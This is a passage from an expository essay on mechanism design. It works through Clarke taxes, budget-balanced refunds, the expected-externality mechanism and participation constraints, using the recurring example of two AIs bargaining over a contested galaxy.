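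$$v_2 - \frac{2v_3 + (n-2)v_2}{n} = \frac{2}{n}(v_2 - v_3).$$

If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they cut that interval into $n+1$ pieces of equal average length. The gap between $v_2$ and $v_3$ therefore averages $1/(n+1)$, and the average loss is

$$\frac{2}{n(n+1)}.$$

The tax left over after refunds is 1/6 for three agents and about 0.018 for ten. For two agents it is 1/3, the entire tax, because each agent's refund is based on the second-highest report among the others, and there is only one other agent.

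Green and Laffont's remedy gives up a little efficiency to balance the budget exactly. It excludes one randomly chosen agent from the decision, holds a Vickrey auction among the rest, and gives the proceeds to the excluded agent. The excluded agent cannot affect the price, so it has no reason to lie. The galaxy goes to the wrong agent only when the draw excludes the one that values it most, which happens with probability $1/n$. With evenly spread values the average loss is $1/(n(n+1))$, half of Cavallo's. The table gives the average value the group keeps, which would be 0.5 under a plain lottery for any number of agents.

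| Agents | Clarke's tax, destroyed | Cavallo's refunds | One agent excluded at random | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.909 |

With two agents, excluding one lets the other take the galaxy without paying, so the procedure is just a coin toss. Mishra and Sharma show that no rule for two agents can do better if it balances the budget, treats the agents alike and bases each agent's chance of winning only on its rank. With nine or more agents, Mishra and Sharma's own rule gives the object to the highest-value agent more often than random exclusion does. With 14 agents it does so more than 99% of the time, while random exclusion needs 100 agents to reach that rate.

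For decisions in general, Nath and Sandholm prove that any rule that balances the budget, makes honesty a dominant strategy, treats all decisions alike and doesn't randomise must ignore the report of at least one agent. They call this agent a sink, and it collects what the others pay. In a merger of two, the other agent then decides everything. If there are two possible decisions and each agent's values lie within a range of width 1, picking this dictator by coin toss instead of fixing it in advance cuts the pair's worst-case loss from a full unit of value to half a unit. Nath and Sandholm prove that no randomised rule can bring the worst-case loss below 1/7, and their computer calculations put the limit above 0.2. They leave finding the best rule to future work.

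Other researchers have looked for better refunds instead. In 2009, Guo and Conitzer, and separately Moulin, found a rule that returns the largest possible share of the tax in the worst case. It bases each refund on a weighted sum of the others' ranked reports. For one object and ten agents, it always returns at least 98% of the tax, against 80% for Cavallo's rule. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) use a language model to search for refund rules. The model writes short programs that compute a refund from the others' reports, an evaluator scores the programs on random values, and the model builds on the best ones. A correction step lowers any refunds that could add up to more than the tax.

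They tested this on four bidders competing for two identical items, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the Clarke tax averages 0.8. On the test sample, Cavallo's rule returned 0.4935, the best program 0.5838, and a program written to imitate a neural network 0.5917. The neural network itself returned 0.6254, but its rule is much harder to read. During the search, the model rediscovered Cavallo's rule. The two programs returned 18–20% more than Cavallo's rule, but they are fitted to one number of bidders and one distribution of values.

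None of this carries over easily to a full merger. Cavallo considers rules that are efficient, make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, never run a deficit, and never leave an agent worse off than with nothing. Cavallo proves that no such rule can give a refund to an agent whose values can be anything at all. In the three-option merger, B could have reported that it also likes A's goal best. Nobody would then owe any tax, so there would be no money for a refund. B's refund cannot depend on B's report, so it must be zero whatever B reports. Some refunds become possible when there are limits on what the agents could plausibly value, and in Cavallo's simulations the share of the tax returned rises as the agents' interests become more exclusive.

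Two agents who accept the risk of a small loss can do better than Cavallo's rule allows. In the galaxy example, let each agent receive the other's report or 1/2, whichever is smaller, and let each pay a flat charge of 1/4. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, because neither agent's refund depends on its own report. The refunds never exceed the tax either: the lower report covers one of them, the other is at most 1/2, and the flat charges take back 1/2. On average the agents destroy only

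$$\frac13 - 2\cdot\frac38 + \frac12 = \frac1{12},$$

and they keep 7/12, about 0.583, which beats the coin toss. Each agent also expects at least as much as from the coin once it knows its own value. An agent with value $v$ expects $v^2/2 + 1/8$ instead of $v/2$, and the difference is $(v-\tfrac12)^2/2$, which is never negative. The risk is that both values turn out to be below 1/4, which happens one time in sixteen. Both agents then end up with less than nothing.

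### Paying someone outside the merger

Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed that automated agents pay the tax to agents that have no part in the decision. They divide a society of agents into voting groups. Agents whose goals involve the same objects vote together, and indifferent agents form their own group. Each agent that owes tax spreads it equally over the agents outside its group, or pays it to one of them at random. A liar can still raise the tax on others in its group, but it no longer receives any of that tax. The agents need no common currency, since a debtor can settle its debt later by working towards the recipients' goals. Ephrati and Rosenschein ask how anyone would enforce such debts, and whether an agent might keep joining voting groups to avoid paying. In a merger the debtor would disappear, and its successor would have to honour the debt.

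Paying the tax to an outsider works in a populous society. But if two AIs hold everything within reach, there is nobody outside to pay. If a third AI exists, it may be the rival that the merger was meant to hold off, and the tax would strengthen it. Humans or other weaker parties might serve as recipients if their gains don't matter to either AI. The merging AIs could also create a recipient, but they would have to agree on what it wants, and each would prefer one that shares its own goals.

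Indifference matters because B's report sets what A pays. Suppose B gets a benefit of $\alpha$ from each unit that the recipient receives. B then gains whenever A wins and pays more. If A is honest, its value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B's value is $b$, then B's best report is

$$\frac{b+\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a B that values the galaxy at 0.6 reports about 0.64, and a B with no use for it reports 0.09. If the recipient is B's enemy, $\alpha$ is negative and B understates its value. The average damage to the decision is modest, at $\tfrac16\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\right)^2$, or 0.0014 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.019 for $\alpha = 0.5$. But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, since B's best report now depends on what it believes about A. Complete indifference to the recipient also seems unlikely for an agent with broad goals. For example, an AI that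 wants as many happy minds as possible would benefit from any recipient that creates some.

The remaining option is to destroy the tax. Cavallo shows that a group can run his refund scheme without a central authority if its members can publicly destroy resources, no single agent can block the outcome or the payments, and all but one of the agents together can block them. In a group of two, "all but one" means a single agent, so the last two conditions can't both hold.

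Two agents also have a reason to cancel the destruction once the reports are in and A has the galaxy, because both would rather divide the 0.6 units than destroy them. If they expect to do that, B will raise its report to increase the sum they later divide, just as the heirs would.

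## The expected-externality mechanism

Two agents that follow Clarke's rule have to destroy what they pay. Under the expected-externality mechanism they pay each other instead, so the payments always sum to zero, and the galaxy still goes to the agent that values it more. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a version of the mechanism in 1979, as did Kenneth Arrow. The impossibility theorem for balanced rules doesn't apply to it because it is only Bayesian truthful, not dominant-strategy truthful. The mechanism therefore works only if the agents' beliefs about each other meet several conditions.

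### The rule and its proof

A Groves payment gives agent $i$ the value that the others get from the decision. The expected-externality mechanism gives it the average of that value over all the types the others might have. Write $\theta_i$ for agent $i$'s type, $r_i$ for its report, $\theta_{-i}$ for the types of the others, and $d^*$ for the efficient decision given a set of reports. The expected value that agent $i$'s report creates for the others is

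$$g_i(r_i) = E_i\Big[\sum_{j \neq i} v_j\big(d^*(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_j\big)\Big],$$

where $E_i$ is the average according to agent $i$'s beliefs. With $n$ agents, the payment to agent $i$ is

$$t_i = g_i(r_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j(r_j).$$

The other agents fund each $g_j$ in equal shares. In the sum of all payments, $g_j$ appears once with a plus sign and $n-1$ times with the factor $-1/(n-1)$, so the total is zero whatever the agents report.

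To see that honesty is best on average, suppose the others are honest. The second term of $t_i$ doesn't depend on agent $i$'s report, so agent $i$ wants to maximise

$$E_i\Big[v_i\big(d^*(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i\big) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\big(d^*(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_j\big)\Big].$$

For every combination of the others' types, an honest report leads to the decision with the largest possible sum inside the brackets, so honest reporting is also best on average.

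The expected-externality mechanism follows Groves's argument but takes an average at the end. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that if honesty only has to be best on average, the term $h_i$ in the Groves payment may depend on agent $i$'s own report, provided its expected value doesn't. This makes it possible to balance the budget.

### The galaxy without waste

In the contested galaxy, a report of $a$ by agent A leaves the galaxy to B whenever B's value is above $a$. On average, this is worth

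$$\int_a^1 b \, db = \frac{1-a^2}{2}$$

to B. A receives this amount and pays B the corresponding amount for B's report, so A's net payment from B is $(b^2-a^2)/2$. Put more simply, each agent pays the other half the square of its own report, whether it wins or loses. With reports of 0.9 and 0.6, A pays 0.405 and B pays 0.18, so A hands over 0.225 on balance. That leaves A with 0.675 and B with 0.225. Clarke's rule would have left A with 0.3 and B with nothing.

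An A with value $v$ that reports $a$ wins with probability $a$. It expects

$$va + \frac{1-a^2}{2} - \frac13,$$

where 1/3 is the average amount it owes for B's report. The derivative is $v - a$, so the best report is $a = v$. A slightly higher report raises A's chance of winning by the same small amount and costs $a$ times that amount, so A should keep raising its report until it reaches its true value. An honest A expects $v^2/2 + 1/6$, which averages 1/3 over its possible values. The same goes for B, so the pair keeps the full 2/3.

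The agents can also agree in advance on a fixed payment between them, which doesn't affect honesty. If B pays A an extra 1/15, A expects 60% of the total and B 40%. Unlike a weighted decision, this never sends the galaxy to the wrong agent. *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2003) proves more generally that once a balanced honest rule exists, fixed payments can divide the expected total in any proportion. This result doesn't settle whether an agent that already knows its own value would agree to join.

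### What an agent must believe

Under this mechanism, unlike VCG, an agent can gain by learning the other's report in advance. If A has value 0.9 and learns that B has reported 0.6, A can report slightly more than 0.6, win, and pay almost nothing instead of 0.225. Both agents must therefore commit to their reports before either sees the other's. Secret inspection is also a problem, because it gives one agent better information than the payments are designed for.

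Suppose B's value lies between 0 and 1/2 and A knows this, but the payments are designed for values between 0 and 1. A report of $a$ now wins with probability $2a$, up to $a = 1/2$, and still costs A $a^2/2$. A maximises $2va - a^2/2$ by reporting $2v$, or 1/2 if that is smaller, since a report of 1/2 is certain to beat B. If A's value is 0.2, its best report is 0.4. If its value is 0.9, it reports 0.5 and pays 0.125, instead of the 0.405 it would pay for reporting 0.9.

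If B is honest, A's exaggeration sometimes wins A a galaxy that is worth more to B. The average loss is 1/96. The efficient decision would achieve 13/24, and always giving A the galaxy would achieve 1/2, so the wrong belief wastes a quarter of the 1/24 that the reports could add. Smaller errors in the belief do much less harm. If B's values really range from 0 to $s$, the loss is $s^2(1-s)^2/6$, or about 0.001 for $s = 0.9$.

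A's incentive to report honestly also depends on A expecting B to be honest. If B's values do range from 0 to 1, but A expects B to report only half its value, A again expects reports between 0 and 1/2 and exaggerates exactly as before.

A's belief doesn't have to be true. If A wrongly believed that B's value could be anything from 0 to 1, it would still report honestly, and the galaxy would go to the right agent. But the designer has to know what A believes, because the payments depend on it. If A believes that B's value lies between 0 and 1/2, the formula charges A $a^2$ for a report of $a$ up to 1/2, and A's best report is again its true value. The designer can't simply ask A what it believes, because A could claim to be certain that B values the galaxy at 1, report 0 for itself, and collect a full unit.

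### When one agent's value is evidence about the other's

The formula also requires types to be independent, meaning that an agent's beliefs about the others don't depend on its own type. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this requirement "very restrictive" because it makes every agent's beliefs common knowledge.

Suppose the galaxy is either rich in metals, in which case both agents value it at more than 1/2, or poor, in which case both value it at less. Within the relevant half of the range, the two values are independent and evenly spread. Each agent knows its own value, and therefore which half the other's value is in. Suppose the payments are designed for independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If A's value is 0.2, it reports 0.4, as in the previous example. If A's value is 0.9, it knows that B's value is above 1/2, so raising its report above 1/2 increases its probability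 of winning twice as fast as the payment design assumes, and it reports 1.

In this case a different rule works. If both reports are in the same half, the higher one wins and each agent pays the other the full square of its own report, to match the doubled effect on the odds. If the reports are in different halves, the higher one wins and pays the other agent 1/4. The payments balance, and neither agent gains by lying about the half:

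- An agent with a value $v$ below 1/2 that claims to be in the upper half gets the galaxy for 1/4, a gain of $v - 1/4$. Honesty gives it $v^2 + 1/12$ on average, which is always more.
- An agent in the upper half that claims to be in the lower half receives 1/4. Honesty gives it at least 1/3.

When the reports disagree, there is no way to tell from them who lied, and the rule can only move resources from one agent to the other. A larger payment deters exaggeration but rewards understatement. Here any payment between 1/6 and 1/3 prevents both, but in other cases there may be no such payment.

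### The compatibility condition

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's 1979 paper replaced independence with a weaker requirement on beliefs, the compatibility condition. It took the form of a system of equations that was hard to interpret. d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, give a slightly weaker condition that is easier to understand. It holds if, for any total $R(\theta)$ that depends on the agents' types, there are payments $c_i$ such that

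$$\sum_i c_i(\theta) = R(\theta)$$

and no agent can raise the average of its own $c_i$ by misreporting its type. In other words, the agents can hand out or collect any total without giving anyone a new reason to lie.

An efficient, balanced rule can then be built by starting with VCG payments, setting $R$ equal to the surplus they leave, and adding the payments $c_i$, which return that surplus exactly. Honesty is best under each set of payments, so it is best under their sum. The 2003 paper describes two hypothetical offices doing this work. A "preference bureau" uses the agents' value functions to set VCG payments, and a "beliefs bureau" uses their beliefs to cover whatever is left over. The 2004 paper proves that the condition is also necessary for balancing every honest rule in this way.

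Independence satisfies the condition, but it is enough for one agent's beliefs to be the same for all its types. In the galaxy example, let that agent be A. The Clarke tax is the smaller of the two reports, and if A reports $a$, it expects the tax to average $a - a^2/2$. The mechanism pays B this amount and pays A the actual tax minus this amount, so the two refunds add up to the tax. A's refund averages zero whatever A reports, and B's refund does not depend on B's report.

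Together with the tax, this amounts to a simple procedure. A names a price $a$. B either takes the galaxy and pays A $a^2/2$, or leaves it and receives $a - a^2/2$. These payments differ by exactly $a$, so B takes the galaxy when it is worth more than $a$ to B, and needs no beliefs about A to decide. A expects $va - a^2/2$ and does best to name its true value. The pair keeps 2/3 on average, and if B pays A a further 1/6 in advance, each expects 1/3. The 2003 paper credits Crémer and Michael Riordan with the general result, from 1985, that when types are independent, there is a balanced efficient rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy for all agents but one.

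### Why two agents are the hard case

With only two agents, the condition is no weaker than independence if their beliefs come from a common prior. A balanced rule may still exist for particular values when the condition fails, as the example of the rich and poor galaxies shows. d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (1990), in *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*, examine when such a rule exists.

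If each agent has only two possible types, there is always an efficient, balanced rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy. Suppose each agent values the galaxy at either 0.4 or 0.8. If the reports differ, the agent with the higher one gets the galaxy and pays the other 0.3. If they are the same, a coin flip decides and nobody pays. An agent that misreports its value always ends up 0.1 worse off. For example, an agent with value 0.8 that reports 0.4 gets 0.4 instead of 0.5 against a low report, and 0.3 instead of 0.4 against a high one. Refunding the Clarke tax can't balance the budget for these values, but the gap between 0.4 and 0.8 allows prices other than Clarke's.

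This can fail when the agents have more than two types. In the 1990 paper's example, two agents decide whether to go ahead with a project. Agent A values it at −10, −5 or 1, and agent B at −6, 4 or 6. The project is efficient when the two values sum to more than zero, which happens for the pairs (−5, 6), (1, 4) and (1, 6). Let $t(a,b)$ be B's payment to A when they report $a$ and $b$. Honesty is a dominant strategy only if all of the following hold.

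| True values | Lie to deter | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (−5, 6) | A claims −10 and stops the project | $t(-10,6) + 5 \le t(-5,6)$ |
| (1, 6) | A claims −5 | $t(-5,6) \le t(1,6)$ |
| (1, 6) | B claims 4 | $t(1,6) \le t(1,4)$ |
| (1, 4) | B claims −6 and stops the project | $t(1,4) \le t(1,-6) + 4$ |
| (−10, −6) | A claims 1 | $t(1,-6) \le t(-10,-6)$ |
| (−10, −6) | B claims 6 | $t(-10,-6) \le t(-10,6)$ |

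Read from top to bottom, the requirements imply that $t(-10,6) + 5$ is at most $t(-10,6) + 4$, which is impossible.

The 1990 paper then extends this contradiction to rules under which honesty only has to be best on average. Each agent's type now includes both its own value and its knowledge of the other's value. If an agent is certain of the other's value, its average payoff is just its payoff against that value. The rule can ask the agents for everything they know, but when their reports conflict, any penalty for one agent is a reward for the other, as in the galaxy example. So no balanced rule both makes the efficient decision and makes honesty best on average. The failure persists under small changes in the agents' probabilities in any direction, so it holds on an open set of beliefs and doesn't depend on exact certainty. The paper reports that the same construction works for any two-agent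 problem, with a finite number of types, that has no efficient balanced rule with honesty as a dominant strategy.

This is a problem for a merger of two AIs, because rivals that have studied each other closely would have roughly the beliefs that cause the failure.

The 1990 paper proves that with three or more agents, efficient balanced rules exist for nearly all beliefs, whatever the agents value. The 2003 paper gives a construction that uses bets. Suppose A's type affects what it expects C to report. B pays A an amount proportional to the logarithm of the probability that A's claimed type gives to C's actual report. With this kind of bet, known as a scoring rule, an agent gets the best average return by stating its true beliefs. B can't influence the bet because it depends only on the reports of A and C. With two agents, A would have to bet with B on B's own report, and B could change its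 report to win the bet.

If the stakes are high enough, the bets outweigh anything an agent could gain by influencing the decision, so the agents would report honestly even under a rule that picks decisions against their interests. The stakes must be larger when an agent's type has less effect on its expectations, so agents with nearly independent types might have to bet more than they own. The positive result has exceptions even with three agents, and the 2003 paper constructs one in which each agent has four types. Kosenok and Severinov (2002) find that, under similarly general conditions for three or more agents, balanced rules can also leave every agent willing to join.

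### The robustness critique

Many economists are uneasy about rules that depend on beliefs. Robert Wilson made the standard complaint in 1987, in a passage quoted in Daske's *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design* (2018). Wilson thought that the rules of trade might be common knowledge, but that one player's probability assessment of another's preferences usually isn't. He expected progress in game theory to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". The payments in the galaxy example depend on such probability assessments.

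If payments depend only on the reported values, the budget can't balance in general when honesty must be best whatever the agents believe. An agent might be certain that the other will report 0.6, or 0.61, or any other value, so honesty would have to be a dominant strategy. Bergemann and Morris's *Robust mechanism design* (2005) shows that, when payments are unrestricted, honesty under all beliefs amounts to honesty being each agent's best reply to honest others, whatever their types. This is not always so when payments have to balance, which leaves open a rule that asks the agents for their beliefs as well as their values and adjusts the payments accordingly. For two agents, the 1990 counterexample rules this out in general, because a rule that worked for all beliefs would also have to work for the beliefs in that example.

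*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) uses a weaker test, which requires honesty to be best only when all the agents' values come independently from one distribution, whatever that distribution is. Even so, the paper proves that with more than two agents, no rule that treats them alike can pass this test, provide a public good efficiently and cover its cost exactly.

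An example with three agents illustrates his proof. The project costs 12, and each agent values it at 0, 2 or 11. It is justified if two agents value it at 11, or if one values it at 11 and another at 2, but not if one values it at 11 and the others at 0. In one case, two agents value it at 11 and one at 0.

1. If nearly everyone has value 11, the project goes ahead whatever one agent reports, so its payment can't depend on its report. Three agents with value 11 must each pay 4, so an agent with value 0 that faces two 11s also pays 4.
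2. If nearly everyone has value 0, the case that matters to an agent is the one where a single other agent has value 11. An agent with value 2 then pays at most 2, since it could claim 0 and pay nothing. An agent with value 11 could claim 2 and still get the project, so it also pays at most 2.
3. The three payments then come to at most 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, which doesn't cover the cost of 12.

The payments have to be the same under both distributions, because the rule can't depend on which one is true.

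Defenders of the mechanism can reply that it needs less knowledge than it seems to. In the version where A names a price, only A's belief about B matters, and small errors in that belief do little harm, at least in the galaxy example.

Daske adds a reply that matters especially for rivals. Suppose each agent also cares about the other's payoff, from spite or sympathy, and nobody else knows how much. Under Clarke's rule, a spiteful B would raise its report to make A pay more. This doesn't happen in the expected-externality mechanism for two agents. A's honest report maximises the expected total value of the decision, and the payments make A's expected payoff equal to that total minus a constant. B's expected payoff is the rest, which is that constant, whatever A reports. In the galaxy example it is 1/3. A's feelings about B's payoff therefore give A no reason to lie, and the rule needs no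 beliefs about them. But this result still assumes that each agent's beliefs about the other's value are known and that the types are independent.

### Where shared beliefs could come from

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet suggest two sources of known beliefs. Agents may see each other as random draws from a familiar population, as in work by Green, Kohlberg and Laffont where everyone assumes that the others' values come from the same normal distribution. Or they may gather some evidence first, agree on a class of reasonable beliefs, and have a central agency reject reports that fall outside it.

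Neither is easy for two AIs that are the first of their kind to meet, because they have no earlier mergers to draw on and no agency that both trust. They could show each other evidence of how they came to have their goals, such as their code, training data or designers' instructions. Two AIs built by similar methods on the same planet would have the most evidence of this kind, but each would then have a reason to treat its own values as a clue to the other's, so their types would no longer be independent. AIs from different galaxies would be more likely to have independent types, but each would know much less about how the other was produced.

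Each agent also has a reason to distort any evidence it shares before the agents report their values. Suppose B's value can be anything from 0 to 1, but B persuades A and the designer of the payments that it can't exceed 1/2. A then receives $1/4 - a^2$ for a report $a$ below 1/2 and nothing for a higher one. If A is honest, the average amount that B owes for A's report falls from 1/3 to 1/12. To keep up the pretence, B must never report more than 1/2. It therefore wins fewer galaxies, but this reduces its payoff by only 1/48 on average.

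## Why a stronger party may refuse: participation constraints

Under the expected-externality mechanism, the two agents together get the full 2/3 that the contested galaxy is worth to them on average, compared with 1/2 if they fought over it without using up any resources. But each agent will join only if it expects at least as much from merging as from fighting. An agent that values the galaxy highly and would probably win a conflict may expect more from fighting. Its partner can offer it a fixed payment to join, but if the odds are lopsided enough, no payment is both large enough to persuade the stronger agent and small enough for the weaker one to accept.

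### When an agent decides whether to join

A participation constraint is ex ante if the agent decides whether to take part before it knows its own type, interim if it knows its own type but not the others', and ex post if it can still back out after seeing the result.

Suppose A is certain to win a conflict, and conflict costs nothing. If the agents don't merge, A gets its own value for the galaxy and B gets zero. Before either agent knows its value, each expects 1/3 from the mechanism, but A expects 1/2 from conflict. If B pays A a fixed amount between 1/6 and 1/3, both expect to do at least as well by merging as by fighting.

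Once the agents know their values, no fixed payment from B to A works for all possible values. If A values the galaxy at 1, it expects 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 from the mechanism, so it needs at least another 1/3 to give up a galaxy it could take. If B values the galaxy at 0, it expects 1/6, so it will pay at most 1/6. Hellwig finds the same pattern for public goods, where the expected-externality mechanism satisfies ex ante but not interim participation constraints.

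An agent can also regret joining after it sees the result, even if the two sides are equally strong. If A values a galaxy at 0.9 and B values it at 0.6, the mechanism leaves B with 0.225, while an even chance of winning the galaxy is worth 0.3 to B. B was right to join, because its expected payoff beforehand was about 0.347, but it would walk out after seeing the result if it still could.

Two merging AIs are normally in the interim position, because each had its goals before it met the other and can work out how much the galaxy would advance them. An agreement could instead be ex ante if the AIs' designers signed it before training finished, or if two AIs agreed on how to allocate galaxies that neither had surveyed. The second case is only partly ex ante, because an AI that wants as much matter as possible already knows that it will value nearly any galaxy highly.

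### The 21% threshold

Let $r$ be the probability that A would win a conflict, and suppose both agents know it. (If only one side knows the odds, there is a further reason to lie, which a later section covers.) The winner takes the whole galaxy and the fighting itself causes no losses, so if A values the galaxy at $v$, its fallback is worth $rv$. Zheng, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Peace*, notes that the literature on conflict resolution models conflict this way, as the outside option in a peace negotiation.

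If B pays A a fixed amount $c$ to join, A's expected gain over its fallback is

$$\frac{v^2}{2} + \frac16 + c - rv = \frac{(v-r)^2}{2} + \frac16 + c - \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

This is smallest when $v = r$, so A's most reluctant type places an intermediate value on the galaxy. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) explain why in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*. An agent with value $r$ wins the galaxy under the mechanism with probability $r$, the same as in a conflict. On average it neither buys nor sells, so it gains least from the deal.

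Every type of A will join if $c \ge r^2/2 - 1/6$. By the same calculation for B, every type of B will join if $c \le 1/6 - (1-r)^2/2$. Some payment satisfies both conditions exactly when

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 \le \frac23.$$

The value of $r$ must lie between $\tfrac12(1 - 1/\sqrt3)$ and $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\sqrt3)$, or about 21.1% and 78.9%. If the weaker agent's chance of winning is below about 21%, some types of at least one agent will refuse.

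At 60–40 odds, A would refuse to join without a payment if its value were between about 0.44 and 0.76. Any payment from B between 0.013 and 0.087 solves this, including the payment of 1/15 that would give A 60% of the expected total. Baliga and Sjostrom quote the idea that war usually leaves both sides worse off than if the expected loser had compensated the expected victor.

At 90–10 odds, a B with value 0.1 will pay at most 0.162, but an A with value 0.9 needs at least 0.238. If B pays 0.162, A will refuse whenever its value is above about 0.51.

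A different payment rule would not help. Under any efficient rule, an agent with value $v$ wins with probability $v$. For honest reporting to be best, the agent's expected payoff must rise with its value at a rate equal to that probability, because otherwise it would gain by reporting a slightly higher or lower value. Its expected payoff is therefore $v^2/2$ plus a constant. The two agents' payoffs add up to 2/3 on average, and $v^2/2$ averages 1/6 for each, so the two constants must add up to 1/3. So every efficient, balanced and truthful rule gives the agents the same expected payoffs as the expected-externality mechanism with some fixed payment $c$. By the revelation principle, longer negotiations can't do better.

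Cramton and colleagues studied business partners, divorcing couples and heirs, who each own a share of something that one of them should end up with. A share of $r$ in a good is worth as much to its owner as a chance $r$ of winning it, so their results carry over to conflicts. With two partners and evenly spread values, they find that a rule can work only if the larger share is at most 79%. Their bidding game works whenever any rule does, and leads to the same payments as the expected-externality mechanism, after a fixed payment to the larger owner. Ordinary auctions that divide the winning bidder's payment equally, whatever the partners' shares, work only if neither partner owns more than 57.7%. This is also the limit for the galaxy if $c$ is zero.

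### Other distributions and full mergers

The 21% figure depends on the values being evenly spread. Cramton and colleagues prove that equal shares always work when the partners' values come independently from the same distribution, and that any division short of complete ownership works for some distribution. Loertscher and Marx's *Make or buy or sell* (2023) extends the analysis to firms whose values come from different distributions. Some divisions of ownership always permit efficiency, but they need not be centred on equal shares.

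For example, suppose B's value lies between 0 and 1/2, while A's still lies between 0 and 1. The same calculation shows that an efficient merger is possible if A's chance of winning is between about 42% and 90%. A strong agent is easier to include if it also usually values the galaxy more, because the efficient decision then gives it the galaxy most of the time. Including it is harder when a weak agent cares a great deal about something that the strong agent could take but has little use for.

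For a merger with many possible successor goals, Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* gives a general test that applies when types are independent and vary smoothly.

1. Pay each agent the total value that the others get from the efficient decision (the Groves payment before any deduction).
2. Charge each agent a fixed entry fee, equal to the smallest expected gain over its fallback that any of its types would have.
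3. If the fees cover the payments on average, an efficient, balanced and voluntary merger is possible. Otherwise it isn't.

For the galaxy, the payments average 2/3 and the fees are $(1-r^2)/2$ and $(1-(1-r)^2)/2$, which gives the same threshold as before. The second step may be difficult for a full merger, because it requires finding the most reluctant type among all the combinations of values an agent might have. Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that economists have rarely studied negotiations over several issues with payments and private information about each, although most real negotiations cover more than one issue.

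### When one side is certain to win

At 100–0 odds, the sum of the squares is 1, above the limit of 2/3. A must receive at least 1/3 and B will pay at most 1/6, which leaves a shortfall of 1/6. This is a case of a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. They showed that when one party owns an object, the other may or may not value it more, and each knows only its own value, no budget-balanced rule can always give the object to the party that values it more and also leave both willing to take part. An AI that can take the galaxy whenever it likes corresponds to the owner.

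Segal and Whinston's account of the theorem explains the size of the shortfall. Moving the galaxy from A to B requires both agents, so each contributes the entire gain. To be honest and willing to join, each must expect to receive its full contribution. The gain averages 1/6, so the two agents would have to receive 1/3 between them, and a mediator would have to supply the other 1/6, as much as the merger gains. They prove that the same holds for any two agents with a fixed fallback if each has a possible type for which the fallback is always the efficient outcome. In the galaxy example, these types are an A with value 1 and a B with value 0.

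The theorem also implies that two equally matched agents have a reason to merge before they fight. At 50–50 odds, every type gains at least 1/24 from merging. Once one of them has won the galaxy, the odds are in effect 100–0, and efficient resale is impossible. Cramton and colleagues make the same point about governments that allocate licences by lottery and let the winners resell them.

When an efficient merger is impossible, a less efficient one may still be available. Suppose each agent says only whether its value is above or below 1/2. If their answers differ, the higher one buys the other's chance of winning the galaxy, at a price of 1/2 for the whole galaxy. At 90–10 odds, A would sell its 90% chance for 0.45 or buy B's 10% chance for 0.05. If their answers match, the galaxy is awarded at the original odds. Honesty is a dominant strategy, the payments balance, and neither agent pays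 more for a chance than it is worth to it. The agents trade half the time, and the gap between their values then averages 1/2. The expected gain over the fallback is 1/8, three quarters of the full 1/6, whatever the odds of winning. Myerson and Satterthwaite found the best voluntary rule for 100–0 odds and evenly spread values. It gives B the galaxy only if B's value exceeds A's by at least 1/4, and it achieves a gain of 9/64, or 84% of the full gain.

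So private information alone gives the stronger agent no reason to prefer war to every possible merger. But that agent may refuse a merger designed to be efficient, and the two may then fail to find a cruder one.

### How the cost of conflict helps

Conflict usually destroys something, and this makes both agents more willing to merge. Suppose it costs A an amount $k_A$ and B an amount $k_B$ in other resources, whatever their values. A then accepts a payment smaller by $k_A$, and B will pay up to $k_B$ more. Only the sum of the two costs matters, because the fixed payment can shift the benefit from one agent to the other. An efficient merger is possible when

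$$k_A + k_B \ge \frac{r^2 + (1-r)^2}{2} - \frac13.$$

Conflict might also damage the galaxy itself. If it destroys a fraction $\delta$ of the galaxy, A's fallback is $r(1-\delta)v$, and the condition becomes

$$(1-\delta)^2\big(r^2 + (1-r)^2\big) \le \frac23.$$

The table gives the smallest cost of either kind that makes an efficient merger possible.

| Odds of winning | Total cost in other resources | Or part of the galaxy destroyed |
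|---|---|---|
| 75–25 | none | none |
| 80–20 | 0.007 | 1% |
| 90–10 | 0.077 | 10% |
| 95–5 | 0.119 | 14% |
| 100–0 | 0.167 | 18% |

These losses are small compared with those in the wars that Alexander describes. Since the galaxy is worth 1/2 on average to either agent, a conflict loss of a third of that would make an efficient merger possible at any odds.

The most lopsided conflicts are probably also the least destructive, because an AI that is certain to win may be able to take the galaxy before the other can respond. A weaker AI that can't win may still be able to make conflict destructive, and this ability could help it more in a negotiation than a slightly better chance of victory. At 90–10 odds, an efficient merger becomes possible if the losses from conflict rise to 0.077, or if the weaker side's chance of winning slightly more than doubles.

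Both calculations assume that the agents know what they would lose in a conflict and that a refusal to merge doesn't change the fallback. In practice, the other agent learns something about the refuser's values from a refusal, and may fight harder or less hard as a result.

### Choosing the fallback in advance

If the agents or their designers can choose the fallback, they can choose one that every agent will prefer to leave. Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, identify a fallback that makes every agent willing to participate when types are independent and each agent knows its own values. It is a lottery that selects each outcome with the same probability as the mechanism would.

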